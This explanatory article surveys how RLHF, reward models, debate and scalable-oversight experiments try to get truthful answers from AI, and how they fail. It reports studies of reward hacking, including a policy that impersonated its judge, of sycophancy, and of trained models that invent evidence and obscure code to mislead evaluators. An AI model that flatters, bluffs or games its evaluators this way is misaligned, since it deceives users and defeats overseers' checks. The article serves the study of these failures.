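# Debate, human feedback and reward learning as ways to get truthful answers from advanced AI, and how they fail

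## What is rewarded when a person judges an answer

Debate, human feedback and reward learning are methods for training AI systems on human judgement. Most of the work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Developers then train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions, which requires some way to tell which answers are good. A computer can check answers in arithmetic, but for most questions a person, or a second model in the person's place, has to read the answer and judge it.

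Training that rewards the answers a person approves of can be no better than that person's judgment. A person who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one will reward both, and AI safety researchers expect this to happen more often as systems come to know more than the people judging them. Proposals for getting truthful answers anyway include training on people's preferences between answers, inferring people's goals from what they do, giving the evaluator critiques or smaller questions to work with, and having two systems argue against each other.

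### The loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a question. An evaluator (in debates, a judge) gives a verdict on the answer. The verdict becomes a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. When the aim is to infer a person's goals, the person's behaviour replaces the explicit verdict.

A policy does not store one answer per question. It gives every possible answer some probability and draws from them. Suppose that, asked which river runs through Turin, it says "the Po" 30% of the time and "the Arno" 70% of the time. The evaluator accepts the first and rejects the second, and each update shifts some probability towards the Po. Over many thousands of questions the policy drifts towards whatever raises its expected reward, which for a question *q* is

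expected reward = Σ π(*a* | *q*) · *r*(*q*, *a*), summed over the possible answers *a*,

where π(*a* | *q*) is the probability of giving answer *a* and *r* is the reward for it. Truth does not appear in the formula. It has an influence only so far as *r* happens to follow it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward *r* on people's verdicts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as reinforcing behaviour that human evaluators rate highly and penalising behaviour they rate poorly. Usually the reward comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's verdicts. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model gives the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes independently eight times on each answer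 and the reward is the average, so an answer that wins six votes gets 0.75.

### True, believed, accepted

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. An answer is approved if the evaluator accepts it. An answer can easily meet some of these standards and not others. A model that repeats a common misconception it has learned is honest but not truthful, and an evaluator who shares the misconception will approve the answer.

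Honesty does lead to truthfulness if the system's beliefs are all true. But Evans and colleagues argue against enforcing honesty alone, partly because nobody has a settled way of reading off what an AI system believes, and partly because of a loophole: if training rewards honesty and also rewards some falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They prefer truthfulness as a standard, since one can check a statement against the world without a theory of machine belief. (That does require somebody who knows how the world is, and the trouble with a weak evaluator is that he or she often doesn't.)

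Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately. They gave a model a task with a reason to misstate some fact, such as writing a press statement when the fact was embarrassing. Then they asked it neutral questions about the same fact and took its consistent answer as its belief. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, whether or not the belief was right. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). This shows that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest. But the pressure came from the prompt and not from a reward, so the experiment gives little evidence about how training on verdicts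 affects a model.

### When misleading pays

Take a hypothetical model that faces 100 questions and knows the answer to 60. The evaluator accepts true answers 90% of the time. If the model says "I don't know" to the other 40, the evaluator is content with that 20% of the time, and the approvals come to

60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 = 54 + 8 = 62.

If it gives convincing falsehoods instead, and the evaluator accepts 70% of those, they come to

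60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.7 = 54 + 28 = 82.

The model gets 60 questions right under both policies. Training rewards the second policy more because it earns 20 more approvals, and all 20 extra approvals are for false answers that the evaluator thought were true.

The evaluator accepts true answers at some rate *a*, false answers at rate *f* and admissions of ignorance at rate *u*. When the model doesn't know the answer, a false answer gets more reward on average than an admission of ignorance if *f* > *u*. When it does know, a false answer gets more reward than the true one only if *f* > *a*. In the example, *a* is greater than *f*, so training does not replace the 60 true answers with false ones. An honest guess with probability *p* of being right gets more reward than an admission of ignorance if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *u*. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive, because if the policy sometimes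 produces both kinds of response, training strengthens whichever gets more reward.

The obvious repair is to punish wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse the case of a grader who gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit at all for admitting ignorance. They propose to announce a confidence threshold *t* and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake, with "I don't know" worth zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right has the expected score

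*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

The penalty works if the grader knows the right answers. With a fallible evaluator, the expected score depends on the chance that the answer is accepted. In the example, the evaluator accepts falsehoods with probability 0.7 and true answers with probability 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 sets the penalty at one point and still rewards bluffing, since a falsehood has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 raises the penalty to four points, so a falsehood has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 and a true answer 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, even a true answer is expected to score no better than silence. The penalty therefore discourages falsehoods while still rewarding true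 answers only if the threshold falls between the two acceptance rates. If the evaluator accepts falsehoods as readily as true answers, no penalty can do both.

### When the system knows more than the evaluator

A more capable model can answer more of the 100 questions correctly, which by itself reduces the incentive to answer falsely. But the acceptance rates also change, probably for the worse. Evans and colleagues compare the evaluator of a very advanced system to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The claim is true but sounds absurd, so the evaluator is likely to reject it, and *a* falls. A system with more expertise than its evaluator can also better predict which errors will be accepted, so *f* rises. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably check for whether it follows the user's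 intentions, is safe to run, or matches the model's description of it.

Training also searches through a great many answers and keeps what scores well, so the policy can learn to regularly exploit a mistake that the evaluator makes only occasionally. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting such errors instead of doing the task well. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained only on a judge model's verdicts began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and earned high rewards for wrong answers to math problems. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, without which the rising reward would have looked like progress.

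The proposals have a chance because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the two prime factors of 8,051. Kalai and colleagues prove a related statistical result for language models. Under conditions they specify, the rate at which a model produces errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, since producing a valid statement implicitly involves ruling out the invalid ones. But their theorem uses the same model for both tasks, so it does not show that a weaker evaluator can check a stronger system.

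The advantage also depends on what the evaluator has to decide. The judge in the 2026 experiment had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed derivation can still end in the correct number, so a judge that finds a flaw may have to work out the right answer itself. A judge that has to do this loses most of the advantage.

### How researchers test oversight

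Scalable oversight is the supervision of a system that is more capable than its supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as reliable supervision, by labels, rewards or critiques, that stays effective once models reach and pass broadly human-level performance. Experimenters can't tell whether oversight worked unless they can check the answers, so they choose tasks with a known correct answer (the ground truth), withhold it from the judge, and put the judge at some disadvantage.

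Experimenters can put the judge at a disadvantage by using a weaker model or by hiding information from it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges a policy of the larger Flash class. The judge alone solves about 67% of the validation problems; the policy starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes tests that hide information, using QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The models have the whole story, and the judge sees only the excerpts they quote. In a long enough exchange, the models would quote the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments. Bowman's group built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, partly to avoid this problem. The judge lacks expertise in these subjects, and internet access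 does not make up for it.

A result for one kind of disadvantage may not carry over to another. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the same article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objects that these tests use questions with clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear-cut. Experimenters can hardly avoid this, because they need known answers to score the results.

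Sandwiching tests how well people can evaluate a model's answers on a task where the model does better than they do but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and experts judge the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Unaided participants got 57.2% right, the model alone got 65.6% at best, and participants who could chat with the model got 75.4%. A published estimate for experts is 90%.

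The 2022 result was encouraging, with some large reservations. The experiment used known answers in place of experts. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of using the model worked. Nobody could do that in the situation the experiment imitates. When the group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time. The sandwiching design also needs a new task once models overtake the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software. Non-experts describe the program they want to a coding model, and the study measures how far the outcome falls short of expert supervision.

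Any such method needs a baseline to outperform. One baseline is direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help. Another is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy resembles the ordinary situation in which a person decides whether to accept what one model says.

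Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, regard consultancy with assigned answers as too easy a baseline, since almost anything should beat hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

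### What they measure

Accuracy can mean the share of the policy's answers that are right or the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes correctness, human approval and evaluation error, and adds the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts as right. For the bluffing model above, correctness is 60% and approval is 82%. Out of 100 answers, the evaluator wrongly rejects 6 true ones and wrongly accepts 28 false ones, an error rate of 34%. The false positive rate, which is the *f* in the condition for when misleading is advantageous, is 28 out of 40, or 70%.

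High judge accuracy can be misleading too. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever a model chooses to say. In their trials on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight. They propose measuring the incentive directly, as the log of the probability the judge gives the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, minus the same for a falsehood. Treating the acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.7 as such probabilities gives about 0.25, so a model that knows the correct answer is rewarded more for arguing for it than for a falsehood. This figure doesn't cover the 40 questions where the model chooses between a falsehood and "I don't know".

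Finally, many papers report the share of the performance gap recovered, a measure from Burns and colleagues:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

They set the floor at the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling at what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 70% under weak supervision, it has recovered half the gap. Kenton and colleagues use a different floor, the best accuracy from training on the judge's verdict without debate, which was 72.6%. Debate reached 74.7% and training on correct answers 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between floor and ceiling, or about 45%. The choice of floor matters a good deal. In the MMLU experiment, people with the model recovered 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts, but only 40% of the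 gap between the model alone and experts.

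## Training on human preferences

RLHF grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define in a formula, such as a robot's backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than a person can give, so the researchers trained a reward model on the person's choices. The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

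*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model, and produced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The preference held among raters who had supplied none of the training data, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. But these figures measure approval, so they would not reveal a bias that most raters share.

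### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model answers each prompt twice, and a rater picks the better answer. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons over scores because people made comparisons much more consistently.

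The developers then fit a reward model, often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 predicts that the better one wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting *r* until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison, the fitting algorithm tries to reduce

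−log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

Only differences count, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a question changes nothing.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to get a high reward without moving too far from the starting policy π0. It maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*a*)/π0(*a*)) over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β controls how heavily this divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers and may be badly wrong about very different ones. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

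This objective has an exact optimum:

π(*a*) ∝ π0(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/β).

Training therefore reweights the answers that the starting policy could already give. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, DPO has the same optimum as training with a separate reward model, so it also has the problem in the next example.

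### How a 70% preference becomes near certainty

Suppose that a question has a right answer with hedges and a wrong answer that sounds confident, and that raters prefer the wrong one 70% of the time. A reward model that fits them perfectly has sigmoid(gap) = 0.7, which gives

gap = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

At the optimum, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one rise by a factor of exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1 this is

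exp(10 · ln(7/3)) = (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800.

A policy that started by giving the two answers equally often now gives the wrong one 99.98% of the time. Even a policy that started by giving the wrong answer 1% of the time ends up giving it 98% of the time.

The reward model here predicts the raters' choices exactly, so the amplification comes from maximising the reward. A policy that imitated the raters would give the wrong answer 70% of the time, but the policy with the highest reward always gives the answer most raters prefer. Only the penalty keeps training from producing that policy. If the policy starts out giving each answer half the time, β = 1 would leave it giving the wrong answer 70% of the time, and β = 0.5 would raise that to about 84%. But a higher β also reduces how much the policy learns from the raters' correct preferences.

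Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001. With a penalty this small, how far the policy moves depends largely on how long training lasts.

By the same arithmetic, if raters prefer the right answer 60% of the time, its odds rise by a factor of (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58. So raters can make many mistakes and still train a good policy, as long as they are right more often than not about each kind of answer. But if they consistently prefer one kind of wrong answer, training will favour it.

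The 70% figure is invented, but there is evidence for the direction of the bias. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those experts marked. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the text sounded assertive.

### Overoptimisation

A real reward model only approximates its raters, and the policy can exploit the difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and defined its scores as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, and optimised policies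 against the proxies.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy gives *n* answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In both cases the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

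best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − γ*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − γ log *d*)

The constants α and γ depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2γ) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then checked it against a run with up to 60,000.

The gold score's rise and fall can be explained by treating the proxy's score as true quality plus an error. Choosing answers with high scores selects for both. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of quality on average, and quality would never fall.

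Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better among those the raters compared, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

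In their runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty did not improve the score at any given distance. They suspected that this result was sensitive to the training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports more benefit from the penalty. Penalised training stayed stable, while an alternative objective that ignores the starting policy led to severe overoptimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible because a penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is still useful without making the reward model more accurate.

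Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers.

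The main addition concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the KL divergence, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

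They tested how the gain depends on *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The formula implies that developers should let a policy move further from its start as they collect more labels, with the distance proportional to the logarithm of the number of labels. Returns diminish very quickly, because raising *M* from a thousand to a trillion only doubles √log *M*.

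All these experiments treat the judgments of the gold model or GPT-4 as correct. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The overoptimisation they measured comes from differences between the reward model and the raters' verdicts. In the 70% example the two match, and the policy still learns to give the wrong answer.

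### AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

For some tasks, developers now use a program instead of human comparisons to check answers, by running code against tests or comparing a number with a known solution. The result can serve as a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that DPO can learn only from preference data, while the policy-gradient methods usually used in RLHF can learn from any reward, including a verifiable one.

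A confident tone does not help a program pass its tests, but poor tests can accept wrong programs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a collection of programming problems with newly generated tests, which accept fewer wrong programs than the original tests did. Training on the original tests would reward some wrong programs that the new tests reject.

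Developers still depend heavily on ratings by human experts or AI models for tasks that are hard to check with a program. Elasky and colleagues give creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples. Human ratings are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so the rated answers come from an older policy. An AI judge (as in RLAIF) can rate new answers as the model produces them, but it can be inconsistent and exploitable, like the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

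Developers can also give the AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric can correct a bias that its writers know about, for instance by giving credit for stating uncertainty. But the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and including "the factual claims are correct" in a rubric doesn't make those claims easier to check. Elasky and colleagues observe that attempts to fix machine ratings often require human experts again to design the rubrics and select the data.

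Many questions involve both kinds of reward. A program can confirm that a piece of code passes its tests, but a person or a model has to judge whether the explanation of the code is accurate. A program can check the arithmetic in a proposed experiment, but not whether the experiment would settle the question. In such cases, Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

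### Which errors the remedies remove

Collecting more labels makes the reward model better at predicting its raters' preferences, but it doesn't correct their bias. In the 70% example, 100 comparisons would give an estimate of 70% for the raters' preference for the wrong answer, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin would shrink to 0.9 points.

Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, and their law held reasonably well when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. But their noise was random and most common where two answers were nearly equal in quality, so on average the labels still favoured the better answer. Errors in the same direction do not average out, and correcting for random mistakes can make them worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, 10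 of every 100 choices in the example are random and split evenly, and 65 of the other 90 favour the wrong answer. The estimated preference for the wrong answer rises from 70% to 72%, and the 4,800-fold increase in the odds becomes about 14,000-fold.

Expert raters can remove the error because they give different verdicts. If experts prefer the confident wrong answer only 40% of the time, training with β = 0.1 cuts the odds of that answer by a factor of about 58. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compares crowdworkers with experts, and its results suggest that expertise helps raters spot errors in assertive text. But experts are scarce, and the gain lasts only while they can tell which answer is right, so hiring them only postpones the problem if systems come to know more than they do.

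Updating the reward model during training addresses a different error. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting labels throughout training lets people see such behaviour and rate it lower. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing training into *k* rounds with fresh labels in each would add γ*d* log *k* to the gold score.

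Wolf and colleagues tried four such rounds, with small policies and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Policies that had moved far from their start got negative gold scores after one round, but positive scores after four. The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

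In that experiment every new label came from the gold model and was correct by definition. Raters who prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time would repeat their mistake in every round. If each round also started from the previous policy and penalised only the distance from that policy, the odds of the wrong answer could rise 4,800-fold each time, or about 23 million-fold after two rounds. Restarting from the original policy prevents this compounding but still allows a 4,800-fold increase. Fresh labels correct a fault only if raters can notice it. Raters can easily notice an endless rally in Pong, but they may be no more likely to notice a well-written falsehood in the tenth round than in the first.

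## What approval teaches: flattery, persuasion and false confidence

Raters can favor answers that agree with them, as well as answers that sound confident. Training on those ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

### Agreement in the preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

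This evidence shows that models trained on human feedback are sycophantic, but not that the feedback caused it. To find out what the feedback rewarded, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from comparisons Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response the rater chose. The statistical model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features.

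The effect was small, with no single feature changing a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. But training can magnify a small preference, as in the 70% example. With β = 0.1, if the answers differed only in whether they agreed with the user, a 56% preference for agreement would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by about 11 at the optimum.

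Sharma and colleagues also tested whether agreeing with a misconception wins more approval than correcting it. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, picked the most convincing of 4,096 responses that agreed with it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's misconception, so vanity doesn't explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and sometimes could not tell which response was true.

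### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed the model's memory and training data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

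Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The trial counted thumbs and preferences, so it had the same weakness as the reward and was very unlikely to expose it.

OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison called the company's note relatively thin, but the explanation makes sense, because people usually rate advice when they receive it, before they find out whether it was any good.

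### Deference and giving way

Rewards for approval cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy when its reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five families of small open models through their training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Each family starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, before any training on sample answers or preferences. The researchers asked each version multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

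Yao and colleagues used probabilities because counting changed answers can give a misleading measure of a suggestion's influence. Suppose one model gives the right option 80% and the suggested wrong one 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the right option leads by ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1. A second model gives them 98% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 3 changes only the first model's answer, although it influenced both models equally. They therefore compared suggestions on questions where the leads were similar.

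They found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's opinion moved it more than an unreliable person's. The models may simply have learned from ordinary text that professors are more often right. Giving way to a user's objection in conversation is harder to defend. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers. Every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, whether or not it had held them firmly. When the objection named another answer, most later versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as shaky ones.

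Some of the later versions had been trained only to imitate sample answers, with no preference training yet. So models can start giving way before anyone rewards approval, even if such rewards strengthen the tendency afterwards.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged whether the action in a short moral vignette was wrong, read one line from the user and then judged again. A control version left out the user's line. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, while others only disputed the model's. Ranking ten of the models by their susceptibility to each kind of pressure gave almost unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than the control did, but a mild dispute added only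 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the dispute 22. The user's line did not shift Claude Opus 5's verdicts, even on vignettes where its repeated answers had been split.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by about 26 points overall under the contrary opinion, but by 92 points on the ten vignettes where it was least decided. The larger shift is likely to be the relevant one for a person who asks for advice on a hard question.

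The vignettes have no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could tell whether a changed answer was a mistake. One model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working.

These tests only count changed answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for this, because sycophancy is about an effect on people and the studies they reviewed do not measure how people perceive it.

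### Evaluators who are paid to be right

A model can also win approval from someone who has no opinion to flatter. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tests whether ordinary training teaches models to do this. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

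The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

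Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
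|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. Approval rose because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. With the second reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The false positive rates were calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it failed.

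The evaluators were as careful after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes for the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540). The effect was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work.

According to the paper, both the untrained and the trained model invented evidence when answering questions about passages. Some of the untrained model's evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model invented statistics that looked authoritative and picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, whereas the trained model stuck to its answer and made reasoning errors that were harder to spot.

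Programs became harder to read after training, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. Evaluators who could not follow the code wrote three to five tests instead, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and the evaluator easily found its error.

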